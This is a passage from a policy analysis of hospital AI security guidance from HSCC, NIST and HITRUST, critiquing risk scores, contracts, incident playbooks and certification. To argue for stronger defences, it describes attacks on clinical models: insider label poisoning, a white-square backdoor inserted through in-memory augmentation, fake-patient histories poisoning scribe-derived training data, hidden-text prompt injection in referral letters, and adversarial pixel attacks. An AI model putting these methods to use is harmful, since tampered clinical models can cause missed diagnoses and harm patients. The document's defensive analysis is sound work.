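The April guide contains stricter examples. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests 24 to 48 hours for reporting security incidents, and two days for AI-related breaches under the agreement that HIPAA requires with contractors who handle patient data. Vendors would also have to:

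- give 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches
- let the hospital test, delay or reject an update, and help it return to the previous version
- disclose changes to the model's architecture or training data
- help investigate incidents and report their root causes
- accept audits of their security controls

Another clause forbids the vendor from training models on the hospital's data without written consent. It mainly protects privacy, but it also blocks one route for data poisoning, because without that consent false records in the hospital's charts cannot reach the vendor's shared model. The hospital is still exposed, through that model, to false records from other customers who did consent.

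Many hospitals will struggle to get these terms. A hospital with 50 beds has little leverage over a company the size of Google. The council's list of risks in buying AI includes one-sided contracts and vendors who refuse to sign a hospital's HIPAA agreement.

### Scoring two systems

The June guide includes a form for scoring a proposed system from 0 to 3 on each of five items. The suggested tiers are Low for a total of 0 to 4, Medium for 5 to 8, High for 9 to 12 and Critical for 13 to 15. The tier determines how closely the hospital examines the vendor and which contract clauses it asks for.

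The council gives no worked examples, so the two systems below are hypothetical, and another committee might score them differently. One is a model that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue. The other is an AI scribe whose notes a physician reads and signs.

| Item | X-ray triage model | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety impact | 3 (high, direct) | 1 (indirect) |
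| Influence over clinical decisions | 2 (shapes them) | 1 (informs them) |
| Autonomy | 1 (a person checks the output) | 1 (a person checks the output) |
| Data sensitivity | 3 (PHI at scale) | 3 (PHI at scale) |
| Equity and bias risk | 2 (likely) | 1 (possible) |
| Total | 11, High | 7, Medium |

The X-ray model's High rating is fairly stable. If a committee gave the model 2 points for autonomy because it reorders the queue without human approval, its total would be 12, which is still High. The scribe would need two more points to leave the Medium tier, and rating an omitted penicillin allergy as a moderate safety risk instead of an indirect one would add only one point.

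Under these scores, the council's main red-teaming recommendation covers the X-ray model but not the scribe, which is arguably easier to attack. Anyone who can book an appointment can speak to the scribe, and its notes may later be used to train other models, as in the fake-patient scenario of Abtahi and colleagues. None of the five items covers who can influence a system's inputs or training data, or where its output goes.

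Another drawback of adding up the items is that a low score on one can offset a high score on another. For example, a calculator that recommends drug doses and stores no patient data could score 3 for safety, 3 for influence, 1 for autonomy, 0 for data and 1 for bias. Its total of 8 is Medium, although someone who tampered with it could kill patients.

Other parts of the two guides treat the scribe differently. A policy template in the June guide places FDA-regulated systems and systems with large-scale PHI in the Critical tier. The April guide sorts systems by their effect on safety and finances, and gives AI-driven triage as an example of High impact.

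| Method | X-ray triage model | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Five-item score | High | Medium |
| Policy template in the June guide | Critical | Critical, if its PHI counts as large-scale |
| Impact levels in the April guide | High | Medium, if a physician reviews every note |

The June guide also has a table of controls for language models, which includes red-team testing for prompt injection and doesn't limit it to any tier. A hospital could therefore cite the guide to justify either testing the scribe or not testing it. The stricter reading would be safer, since a patient or visitor could try to give the scribe spoken instructions.

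Red teaming the scribe alone would still miss the fake patients, because the scribe transcribes their invented histories accurately. Testers would have to follow the notes into the next model's training data. One remedy would be to add a sixth scored item for exposure to attack. If the scribe scored 3 on it and the thresholds stayed the same, its total would rise to 10, which is in the High tier. A simpler rule would move a system up one tier whenever its output may train another model.

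### The threat model template

A threat model describes how someone could attack a particular system and what would stop them. In its April guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council states that hospitals must do AI threat modelling before deployment. For software that records consultations, it lists leaks of sensitive conversations, spoken instructions and unauthorised data collection as threats, but not patients giving false histories.

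The June guide includes a template that lists eight threats, including poisoned training data, altered inputs, prompt injection and a compromised supplier. Each threat has a short health care scenario, such as a crafted radiology image that causes a missed finding. The hospital fills in the likelihood, the impact, its controls and the remaining risk.

The template partly offsets the score's weakness because it covers attacks directly. But the hospital has to rate each likelihood as low, medium or high with hardly any data. It could justify "low" in every row because there are no confirmed poisoning attacks on clinical models in use. A hospital could get more from the exercise by using its access records to list who can write to each data source.

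The template also has no field for later uses of a system's output. A security team could fill in every row for the scribe without noticing that the radiology or cardiology department plans to train a model on the notes. The inventory of data dependencies might reveal the plan if someone compares it with the completed template.

### Responding to an incident

The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes how a hospital should respond when an AI system may have been attacked. The steps run roughly as follows:

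1. Work out which patients and clinical decisions the incident may have affected, and over what period.
2. Take the system out of clinical use and switch to a manual procedure.
3. Preserve the model's weights, configuration and logs before repairing anything.
4. Replace the system's passwords and access keys if an attacker may have them.
5. Isolate the affected data feeds, notify the vendor and ask for help.
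6. Find and fix the root cause, and check whether other systems share the affected component.
7. Revalidate the model and review the care of affected patients before returning the system to use.

In an emergency, a hospital can easily forget to preserve a suspect model. If it immediately retrains or replaces the model, it may destroy the only copy of a backdoor, along with the evidence of what triggered it and whom it harmed. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital may have the logs but not the weights, so the contract should require the vendor to preserve the weights.

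To revalidate a model, the hospital must test it against its original benchmarks and against data representative of the period of the incident. The benchmark test is weak evidence, because the models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did as well on medical benchmarks as clean ones. Data from the incident period is more likely to include the cases that went wrong. But if an insider mislabelled films during that period, the test data may contain the false labels, and a model trained on them will appear accurate. Radiologists who had no part in the original labelling would need to reread a sample of the films.

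The playbook that comes with the guide is mostly a template. It lists six categories of incident, including model failure, adversarial manipulation and data poisoning, and gives warning signs and an example for each. The hospital writes the procedures and decides how large a drop in accuracy should raise an alarm, which the council leaves as "X%".

The guide's examples describe failures that are easy to notice. In one, a sepsis model's sensitivity drops from 0.85 to 0.60, which any competent monitoring should catch. A backdoor that hides four cancers a year would lower sensitivity far less. The guide's warning signs of poisoning are integrity alerts, anomalous data and a compromised source. A technician who mislabels a few films a week under her own account might produce none of these signs.

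Staff will often have to choose a category before they know the cause. The choice matters little at first, because taking the system offline and preserving the evidence are right for both drift and poisoning. It matters more during recovery, when the two need different remedies.

The council recommends holding a practice exercise at least once a year and covering every category every two years. A hospital that holds one exercise a year would need to cover three categories in each. Clinical, security, privacy, legal and operations staff must all take part. An exercise on poisoning would be more useful if the participants did not know in advance whether the cause was an attack.

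### What small hospitals can leave out

The Health Sector Coordinating Council scales its advice to hospital size. Its recommendations on committees define a small hospital as one with fewer than 200 beds, a medium one as having 200 to 500, and a large one as having more than 500. The table shows how the minimum measures increase with size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | An existing committee | A subcommittee | A dedicated committee |
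| Questions to vendors | 15 essential questions | Adds 6 questions | Full questionnaire from the April guide |
| Contract terms | Incident notice, control of updates, limits on training with patient data | Adds documentation of each model release and evidence of bias testing | Adds an AI bill of materials |
| Monitoring and testing | Review of monitoring, with vendor support | Adds checks after updates and periodic audits | Adds continuous monitoring and in-house testing |

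The 15 essential questions cover encryption, access, penetration tests, updates and whether staff can safely switch the system off, but not poisoning. The poisoning question is one of six that a medium hospital adds, so a small hospital that follows the minimum for its size would never ask it. Elsewhere, however, the guide applies the same six questions to every system in the Medium tier or above, whatever the size of the hospital. A small hospital buying the scribe would therefore have to ask them under the rule based on system tier, but not under the rule based on hospital size.

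There is a larger conflict between the guide's maturity model and its minimum requirements for small hospitals. The model rates governance from 1 to 5 in three areas, which are the hospital's oversight of its AI, its compliance with regulations and its use of recognised standards. The lowest rating normally becomes the overall result, so ratings of 4, 4 and 2 give a 2. High-risk systems require at least level 4 before deployment. Level 4 includes periodic audits, but the minimum for small hospitals does not, so a small hospital that did only the minimum could not deploy the X-ray model under the council's rule.

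A rating of 4 would not show that the X-ray model can resist an attack, because the suggested evidence consists of documents such as inventories, approval procedures, audit reports and lists of applicable regulations. The examples do not include test results, so a well-organised hospital could earn a high rating even if altering a few pixels would fool its model.

Small hospitals may rely on vendors for most of their testing. The council accepts recent third-party reports and a vendor's statement that it has fixed the problems, along with targeted tests of local connections. This division of labour is reasonable because a large vendor can hire specialists, and one thorough test can serve hundreds of customers. A hospital with two IT staff would probably learn little from attacking an image classifier itself.

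A vendor's report covers the product as the vendor configured it on the date of the test. It cannot cover the local staff who label films, the outside clinics that send referral letters, or a later decision to fine-tune the model on the hospital's own notes. The vendor may also have chosen the tester and decided what to test. If hundreds of hospitals rely on the same report, they are all exposed to any weakness it missed.

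Some local checks don't need a specialist. A nurse and an IT technician could put hidden text in a fictional referral letter, load it into a test copy of the system and see whether the summary changes. The council recommends that hospitals with few resources test for prompt injection locally. Reviewing who can add training data and having a second person check a sample of the labels also take more time than expertise.

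### Reception

The American Hospital Association (2026) publicised the April guide when it came out and later endorsed the June guide, which its cybersecurity adviser, John Riggi, called "a must-read for all healthcare organizations, vendors and suppliers". His endorsement may persuade hospitals to read the guide, but it came with the release announcement and includes no results from hospitals that had used it.

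Public evidence that hospitals are using the guide may be slow to appear. The guide's template for quarterly reports to a hospital's board includes the number of required AI penetration tests completed, the number of unresolved vulnerabilities and the maturity ratings. Comparing these figures across hospitals would show how far they had followed the advice, but the template marks each report as confidential and for the board only.

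## NIST's draft AI profile of the Cybersecurity Framework

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide gives hospitals new committees, risk tiers and forms. NIST's draft AI profile of its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is less disruptive. It keeps all 106 outcomes of CSF 2.0 and adds advice on achieving them when AI is involved. A hospital that already uses CSF 2.0 can keep its list of outcomes, but has to reconsider what each one requires for an AI system such as a chest X-ray model.

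### What the profile adds

The AI profile is a "community profile", which applies CSF 2.0 to a situation that many organisations share, unlike the profiles that each organisation writes for itself. NIST has written others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft, NIST IR 8596, on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

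The profile is voluntary and covers organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it. Megas and colleagues chose not to define AI, so the profile applies to everything from language models to older expert systems that follow hand-written rules. They assume the organisation already has a working security programme, which a small hospital may not have.

The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to protect a network, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. A hospital's X-ray model belongs under Secure, software that looks for intruders on the hospital's network belongs under Defend, and phishing emails written by a language model belong under Thwart. Secure is the relevant area for attacks on clinical models, with one exception described below.

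Each outcome has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". Megas and colleagues base these ratings on expert judgement and observations in the field, and they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. A high rating does not always come with new advice. For example, managing supplier risks has priority 1 under Secure, but Megas and colleagues say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply and explain why they matter.

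### Five outcomes in a hospital

The table paraphrases five outcomes with their Secure considerations and priorities. The hospital tasks are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

| CSF 2.0 outcome | Consideration for AI | Priority | Hospital task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-07: keep inventories of designated data and their metadata | Track where training data came from and how software transforms them; modified data may be a sign of poisoning | 1 | For each training set, record the source, the people who labelled it and every processing step |
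| ID.RA-01: identify, validate and record vulnerabilities | Include new classes of vulnerability, such as adversarial inputs | 1 | Test the X-ray model with altered images and enter the results in the vulnerability register |
| ID.AM-03: maintain a picture of authorised network traffic and data flows | Separate AI traffic from other traffic, and track connections to model registries and dataset sources | 1 | List the sites from which training software may download files, and investigate any other download |
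| ID.RA-07: manage, assess and record changes and exceptions | Even a small change may have effects that only testing can reveal | 2 | Before each update, run the old and new models on the same films |
| ID.IM-04: maintain and improve incident response plans | Prepare to restrict the model's access, examine logs and restore an earlier version | 3 | Keep dated copies of models and training sets, and practise restoring them |

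The data inventory can help reviewers detect tampering that hashes miss. Training software often crops, rotates or brightens images in the computer's memory without saving the results. Someone who can edit that software could make it add a small white square to some images and change their labels, and the stored files would still match their hashes. Megas and colleagues include in-memory transformations among the metadata to track, which would give a reviewer a record to compare with the software. The inventory would not expose the scripted patient histories, but it would make them easier to find and remove later.

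No patch makes an image classifier immune to adversarial inputs, so their entry in a hospital's vulnerability register may stay open for as long as the hospital uses the model. The hospital could record how often a specified attack succeeded, who could carry it out, and what limits the harm, such as a radiologist who reads every image. The draft's entry does not give an acceptable success rate, so the hospital would have to choose one.

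Tracking downloads could reveal that someone had fetched a doctored copy of a pretrained model from an unfamiliar site. Megas and colleagues suggest sorting traffic by whether it comes from people inside the organisation, its automated processes, its AI tools, or outside. A technician who mislabels films generates only ordinary internal traffic, so this outcome offers little protection against her.

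When a hospital tests an update, it should compare the old and new models film by film. Suppose each misreads 100 of 2,000 test films. Both are 95 per cent accurate, but 40 of the new model's errors could be on films the old model read correctly. If most of those 40 show small tumours in one group of patients, the hospital has a reason to hold back the update and examine the new training data. This comparison would still miss a backdoor unless some of the test films contained the trigger.

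The low rating for incident plans is questionable. Megas and colleagues stress that "foundational" does not mean low priority, but they suggest that these outcomes may be less urgent than the others. Because poisoning can go unnoticed for a year or more, a hospital has to archive old models and training sets long before it knows it needs them. The draft mentions earlier dataset versions only as something a hospital might "potentially" restore.

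Red teaming also has priority 3 under Secure, in an outcome about learning from security tests (ID.IM-02). This seems inconsistent with the top priority given to identifying adversarial inputs, because a hospital can hardly confirm that its model is vulnerable to them without attacking it. It therefore makes sense for hospitals to treat adversarial testing as part of ID.RA-01 and do it early.

### Data as part of the supply chain

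One of the draft's most concrete descriptions of poisoning is in the Defend column, where a hospital concerned with clinical models might not look. An attacker repeatedly sets off a network alarm without doing any damage, until the model stops reporting behaviour that the attacker can then use in a real attack. This works because the model keeps learning, as do industrial attack detectors that retrain on live data. Megas and colleagues suggest validating the data or not letting the model learn during use.

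A clinical model that learns from feedback has the same weakness. If a sepsis alert system retrains on whether nurses dismiss its warnings, anyone who can dismiss warnings can train it to stop issuing them, and exhausted night-shift nurses could do so unintentionally.

The example belongs to GV.SC-01, an outcome on managing supply chain risk. In the Secure column, this outcome has priority 2, and Megas and colleagues advise giving the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. They count all input as part of the supply chain, including what a model receives after training, so a referral letter from an outside clinic would therefore count as a supplied component. A hospital can inspect a software company before signing a contract, but it cannot wait for a clinic to pass an audit before accepting a patient's letter, though it can keep the letter out of the training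 data until someone has checked it.

### From outcomes to controls

A hospital still has to decide which safeguards, or controls, will achieve an outcome such as "manage changes". For each outcome, the draft profile lists the relevant controls from NIST's large catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, and optional for private hospitals.

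An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. NIST is writing a series for AI called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The latest draft, an annotated outline from January 2026, gives sample controls for predictive AI (NIST, 2026). This category would include the X-ray model, while the AI scribe would fall under a later volume on generative AI. Further volumes will cover AI developers and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

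The overlays start from NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, which sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST matches the taxonomy's attacks and mitigations to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to each use. Every sample control ends with the taxonomy's codes for the relevant attacks. The profile uses the taxonomy more loosely, as one of several references for outcomes such as data inventories and vulnerability management.

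The overlay's matching of controls to attack codes still needs work. In the sample control on real-time monitoring, NIST wants automated tools to identify attempts at poisoning and evasion. But that control's only attack code also appears on the control against data exfiltration, so a hospital that searched the overlay by code for poisoning defences would miss the monitoring control.

Access permissions show how the three documents fit together. The profile gives priority 1 to PR.AA-05, an outcome that includes least privilege, and lists SP 800-53 control AC-6 for it. The overlay outline suggests giving training pipelines their own identities and restricting their accounts to specific datasets, and it lists two attack codes. With these limits, a hospital's retraining job could read an approved collection of notes but not every chart.

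The control on quality metrics (SA-15(1)) could have more effect on which models a hospital uses. NIST suggests the metrics can include resilience against known types of attack, and it does not expect organisations to deploy models that do not meet them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide has no such test for attacks. But each organisation defines its own metrics, so a hospital could set a threshold that its model already meets.

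### How much the overlays add

NIST assumes that an organisation has already implemented its "moderate" baseline, a standard selection of controls from SP 800-53. Of the 11 sample controls, five are in that baseline and six would be additions. NIST adapts the explanatory discussion for all 11, but not the wording of the requirements. It adds a specific setting only for vulnerability scanning, which organisations should do at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals they choose. An assessor who checked only the formal requirements could therefore pass a hospital that had ignored most of the advice on AI.

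The next table compares the outline with the five outcomes above. It counts only the controls the draft profile lists for each outcome.

| Outcome | Controls with sample text | Controls proposed without text |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventories | None | None |
| Vulnerabilities | Vulnerability scanning, threat modelling, reuse of threat information | Continuous monitoring, penetration testing, system monitoring |
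| Network data flows | None | Information exchange |
| Changes | Impact analyses | Continuous monitoring, change control |
| Incident plans | None | None |

The outline is weakest on the outcomes that matter most for tracing and recovering from poisoning. NIST says its list is incomplete, and it separately proposes a provenance control, SR-4, that the profile does not list for data inventories. NIST may also be relying on the baseline to cover incident plans. Ordinary backup and response controls would need tailoring to cover old versions of models and training data.

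The moderate baseline may be too low for some medical AI. NIST rates a system's impact as "high" if its failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm, including loss of life. A model that decides which chest X-ray a radiologist reads first could arguably meet that definition. NIST has asked for alternatives to the moderate-baseline assumption and intends to revisit it.

Neither of the outline's two use cases is medical. In one, a model predicts equipment failures from sensor data. In the other, a model screens job applications, and the employer updates it after successful and unsuccessful hires. The hiring case resembles health care because strangers supply the input and later decisions feed back into the model. A hospital could adapt the hiring case's controls for scans and letters that arrive from outside, though it would have to add the clinical risks itself.

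### Criticism of the draft

NIST held a public workshop on the profile on 14 January 2026. According to NIST, participants supported the project but wanted more examples and more on AI agents. They described testing AI systems as a common challenge, and discussed performance metrics, certification and benchmarks as possible ways to make it easier. Some suggested digital signatures and AI bills of materials to protect the supply chain. The draft's tables run to more than 70 pages, and some participants wanted a format that users could filter.

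Participants also asked for resources detailed enough to help small organisations implement the advice, but warned that overly specific guidelines would soon be outdated. NIST could address both concerns by keeping the profile general and putting the details in the overlays. That would suit a large hospital with staff who know SP 800-53, but a hospital with two IT staff would probably need someone to turn the profile and overlays into a short list of tasks.

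*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) also lists AI attack surfaces and governance among the main themes. NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and during the public comment period.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarises submissions from two of the centre's initiatives. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted more emphasis on monitoring and reassessment after deployment, because updates and retraining can introduce new risks. The Hacking Policy Council called for AI red teaming, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and rewards for people who report flaws. Many of the council's members work on deploying and testing AI, so they may benefit from these recommendations. However, independent testing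 would also give hospitals evidence they cannot get from inventories and policies.

The Hacking Policy Council also wants NIST to separate security risks from broader problems such as bias and hallucinations. The draft blurs this line in its entry on threats and their likely impacts (ID.RA-04), which lists concept drift among "attack vectors" alongside data poisoning and adversarial input, although drift needs no attacker. Separate categories would help a hospital assign work once it knows the cause of a problem. Until it does, the security and clinical quality teams would have to investigate together, because bias, drift and poisoning can look alike.

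### Present status

NIST held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. The sessions were to cover ways to strengthen the profile in key technical areas and make it easier to use, according to the invitation (NIST, 2026). NIST had planned to release a fuller draft, the initial public draft, during 2026. In November 2026, the *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the December 2025 text.

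The overlays are also behind schedule. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and complete the series in 2027. The page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the January outline.

The new titles follow an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". COSAiS has become COSIS, though NIST has not changed the documents it had already issued. Both projects still cover ordinary systems, such as an X-ray classifier, as well as unusually capable ones. Hospital staff looking for later drafts will need to search under both names.

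## HITRUST's certification of AI security

NIST leaves each organisation to judge whether it has achieved the outcomes in its profile. HITRUST sells certification, in which an outside assessor compares the organisation's safeguards with written requirements and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate. In November 2024, HITRUST began offering a certification for the security of AI systems.

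### How an assessment works

The applicant chooses the IT systems that the certificate will cover. It then answers three questions about AI: what type of model the system uses, whether confidential data went into the model or its prompts, and whether the model's design is secret. HITRUST adds up to 44 AI requirements, depending on the answers. The systems in the table are examples.

| System | Type of model | Added requirements |
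|---|---|---|
| Drug-dose calculator that follows fixed rules | Rule-based | 27 |
| X-ray triage model trained on patient data | Predictive | 38, or 40 if its design is secret |
| AI scribe fine-tuned on patient notes | Generative | 44 |

HITRUST's AI security requirements can be added to an ordinary HITRUST assessment. Adding all 44 doubles the lightest assessment, e1, from 44 requirements to 88, and increases an i1 from 182 to 226. HITRUST (2024) calls the addition ai1 when it accompanies an e1 or i1, and ai2 when it accompanies an r2.

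HITRUST splits each requirement into numbered elements, and its specification describes five levels at which an assessor can score them. "Policy" and "Procedure" cover what the organisation says it will do and how. "Implemented" covers what it does in practice, which the assessor tests on samples where possible. "Measured" covers whether the organisation tracks its own performance, and "Managed" covers whether it deals with the problems it finds.

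HITRUST allows some deficiencies, so an applicant can be certified despite gaps. For example, the requirement to check training data has four elements, and a vendor that never checked the documents its assistant retrieves would miss one of them. A hospital that relies on a vendor's certificate should ask for the scores on the requirements it cares about.

The assessor submits the results to HITRUST. According to HITRUST (2026), every submission goes through more than 220 automated quality checks and a central review. The review offers some protection against leniency by assessors, who have a reason to please the applicants that hire them.

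### Who can obtain the certificate

The certificate is for organisations that deploy AI systems. HITRUST calls these organisations AI providers. A company qualifies if it builds someone else's language model into its product, even if it never trained or adjusted the model. HITRUST excludes companies whose staff paste documents into a chatbot by hand, because they have an AI-enabled process but no AI-enabled system of their own. It also excludes dataset suppliers and developers whose software nobody has installed yet.

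By this logic, a hospital that trains an X-ray model and runs it inside its own radiology system could apply, but one that only subscribes to an AI scribe could not and would have to look for the vendor's certificate. One vendor, the Health Data Analytics Institute, which sells predictive AI to health care organisations, announced in February that its core systems had earned an r2 certificate with the AI addition (HDAI, 2026).

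The assessment covers only security. It excludes AI ethics (including bias), AI privacy (such as consent to train on someone's data), AI safety (which HITRUST defines as making sure that the system does not harm individuals) and the behaviour of the system's users.

Those boundaries fit hospitals poorly. Data poisoning can look like bias, and an assessor who considers bias out of scope has little reason to investigate why a model performs worse for some patient groups. The assessor also doesn't have to judge whether the model is good enough to use on patients.

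### Three threats and the requirements against them

HITRUST lists 13 threats to AI systems, including evasion, data poisoning and model poisoning. It uses the first two terms in their usual sense, but it uses "model poisoning" to mean altering or replacing a trained model's file, not tampering with updates in federated learning.

The table matches the threats with requirements by what the requirements say. The evidence follows HITRUST's example tests for assessors.

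| Threat | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, data poisoning | The organisation "evaluates the need to take additional measures against AI training data" | A written evaluation, signs that the organisation repeated it every six months, and proof that it took any measures it judged necessary |
| Data poisoning | Someone checks the data for "suspicious unexpected values or patterns" and removes them | Confirmation that checks took place before use and that flagged entries are gone |
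| Data poisoning | Each model has a documented link to its dataset version and pipeline settings | Documentation for a sample of the past year's models |
| Model poisoning | The organisation inspects downloaded models for exploitable vulnerabilities | A sample of downloads, with proof of inspection before use |
| Model poisoning | Changes to models are "documented", "tested" and "approved" | Change records for a sample of models |
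| All three | Security assessments, such as red teaming, consider AI-specific threats | A sample of reports, with proof that the organisation acted on them |

Under other requirements, the organisation must restrict access to data and models, monitor for suspicious changes, and check hashes or signatures on its downloads. These are conventional controls applied to new kinds of files, so they would not stop the technician who mislabels films.

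HITRUST also wants incident plans and practice exercises to cover poisoning and evasion. These measures, combined with the documented link between datasets and models, could be the most useful protection against the technician, because the hospital could trace her films to the models trained on them.

HITRUST's entry on evasion lists the threat as applying to predictive and rule-based models, but not to generative ones. *SafeMed-R1* showed that PGD works on vision-language models too. A vendor whose generative model reads scans could therefore follow HITRUST's list and never consider a pixel attack.

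HITRUST similarly applies the requirement to evaluate extra training measures only when a non-generative machine learning model is in scope, although the maximum of 44 requirements for a generative system appears to include it. The requirement's two examples, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, are mainly defences against evasion, so they offer little guidance on poisoning.

### Processes and results

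Suppose two vendors sell X-ray models that are 95 per cent accurate on unaltered films. Under the same PGD attack, one model's accuracy falls to 70 per cent and the other's to zero. Each vendor writes an evaluation twice a year and decides against adversarial training because a radiologist reads every film. Both have met the requirement, which obliges them only to consider the problem and carry out whatever measures they decide are necessary.

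The "Measured" level does not distinguish between the two vendors either. HITRUST's sample metric for this requirement is the percentage of an organisation's models that went through the evaluation, and both vendors would report 100 per cent.

None of the requirements in the table sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum accuracy under attack. For some of them, an assessor can check more than paperwork, such as whether a vendor actually inspected a downloaded model or whether a given model version can be traced to a particular dataset. These checks verify safeguards, but a hospital still would not know how the model behaves under attack.

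HITRUST accepts statistical methods, automated tools or manual inspection for checking training data, and does not specify how many poisoned samples a check should catch. A vendor could plant 100 mislabelled films in its own data and count how many its software finds, but HITRUST does not require this test. Like any outlier filter, the check may also miss scripted patient histories and discard records of rare diseases.

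Red teaming comes closest to a measured result. HITRUST calls for security assessments before a new model is deployed, before major changes to its infrastructure, and at least once a year. It names poisoning as a threat to consider, unlike the Health Sector Coordinating Council's list of red-team tasks. But the organisation being certified decides which countermeasures to adopt in response to the results. It is also unclear whether a retrained version counts as a "new model". If it doesn't, a model that retrains every month could go through a dozen versions between assessments, with only the vendor's own change tests in between.

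A pass mark for accuracy under attack would have drawbacks. Accuracy depends on the attack and on how much it is allowed to change the input, and a threshold that suits skin photographs may be meaningless for clinical notes. Vendors would also train their models to pass the chosen test. HITRUST could avoid most of these problems by requiring vendors to disclose the attack they used, its settings, and the model's accuracy with and without it. Buyers could then set their own thresholds.

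### Inheriting controls from a provider

Many AI products run on another company's model and cloud service. HITRUST lets an applicant reuse, or "inherit", assessment results from such a provider, as long as the provider takes part in the inheritance programme and has had the same requirements assessed. HITRUST counts 21 of the 44 AI requirements as partially inheritable and four as fully inheritable. (The second number looks too low, since its specification describes at least seven that way.)

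A scribe vendor that uses a large company's language model could inherit that company's result for checks on the original training data. The vendor would still be responsible for checking the clinic notes it used to fine-tune the model and any documents the scribe retrieves. It could not inherit results for threat modelling, red teaming or the assignment of responsibilities. This division is sensible because only the scribe vendor knows who can talk to its product and where the notes go.

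However, the score a vendor inherits is only as reliable as the provider's check. If that check missed false medical articles like those Alber and colleagues planted, every product built on the model has the same flaw despite its good score.

Inheritance seems to save work. According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 69.7 per cent of all assessments in 2025 used it. Assessors spent 34.8 per cent fewer hours on i1 assessments with inheritance than on those without, and 19.4 per cent fewer on r2 assessments. Applicants that inherit may differ in other ways from those that don't, so inheritance may not account for the whole difference.

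### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

Without a certificate, a vendor with 200 hospital customers might have to answer 200 security questionnaires, each worded differently and few of them checked. With one, an assessor examines the vendor's records once, and every hospital can read the result. HITRUST argues that vendors are also easier to compare when the requirements are fixed than when each organisation defines its own controls. This argument is fair, and it matters most to small hospitals, which could not send anyone to inspect a vendor's training pipeline.

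The vendor pays fees for this and has to commit staff time. Some of the work recurs, since the AI requirements include threat modelling at least every six months, a yearly security assessment, and yearly training for developers, data scientists and security staff. A large company can spread the cost over many customers, but a start-up with a good model and only a few hospital clients may decide against certification. The lack of a certificate is therefore weak evidence that a product is insecure.

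Assessors may also be new to the subject. HITRUST's specification includes a 2024 working group's guidelines, which recommend that the team know about AI models and the threats to them but do not recommend any particular AI qualification. For a team that has never assessed an AI system, the guidelines suggest a letter on file explaining how it made up for its inexperience, for instance through training.

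A certificate describes a system at the time of the assessment. In an r2 certification letter that IBM has published, HITRUST makes the two-year term conditional on an interim assessment, no significant changes, and no data breach that the organisation must report by law. A poisoned model may expose no patient data, and so might never trigger the breach condition.

HITRUST writes the requirements, accredits the assessors, reviews their work, sells the certificates and publishes the statistics on how well certification works. This central control probably makes assessments more consistent, but it also means that nobody outside HITRUST routinely checks whether certified AI systems resist attacks better than uncertified ones.

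### The breach rate

HITRUST's main evidence that certification works is the low breach rate among certified environments. It reports that 99.62 per cent of them did not report a breach in 2025, up from 99.41 per cent in 2024 and 99.36 per cent in both 2022 and 2023. HITRUST contrasts this with surveys in which more than 40 per cent of organisations had experienced a breach. The figures are not directly comparable, because the surveys count whole organisations and HITRUST counts only the certified part of each. Organisations that seek certification are also likely to have had better security to begin with.

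HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance*, the web page that promotes the AI certificate, displays the same figure under the words "The Only Certification Proven to Work". But the figure gives almost no information about poisoning. Neither the technician's false labels nor a patient's invented history involves a break-in or a leak of records, so a hospital could use a poisoned model all year and still count among the 99.62 per cent. It would also count if it had suffered a breach and not yet noticed.

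The figure covers all certified environments, whether or not they have the AI certificate. If 100 of them had it and reported breaches at the overall rate of 0.38 per cent, the expected number would be 0.38 breaches a year, and the chance of none would be about two in three. A year without a reported breach among those 100 would therefore prove very little, even about ordinary breaches.

Another of HITRUST's figures seems more relevant. TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* reports that the AI certification "maintained over 97% coverage" of the adversarial AI techniques HITRUST had observed. A technique seems to count as covered if at least one requirement addresses it. In that sense, a requirement to evaluate the need for adversarial training would cover evasion even if the vendor decided against the training.

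### Changes in 2026

HITRUST used to require that the AI assessment accompany an ordinary one. It reasoned that assurance about a model means little unless someone has also examined the application, cloud service and data centre underneath it. In May 2026, HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* announced a standalone version, which should be cheaper and quicker to get. The original reasoning still seems right, because an attacker who can overwrite the model file does not need to poison data. A hospital that receives a standalone certificate should ask who assessed the servers that the model runs on.

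HITRUST has been slower to introduce requirements for organisations that use AI but do not provide it. It first planned them for the second half of 2025, and *Building Trust in AI*, by the security consultancy Tevora, gives a later target of 2026. In November 2026, HITRUST still described only providers of AI systems and platforms as eligible for the certificate.

HITRUST also asked for public comments in May and June. By the end of July, it had announced support for updates on "AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Risk", according to the list of posts in its *How robust is your AI assurance?*. The phrase suggests attackers using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, which is a different problem from attacks on a hospital's models.

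### ISO/IEC 42001

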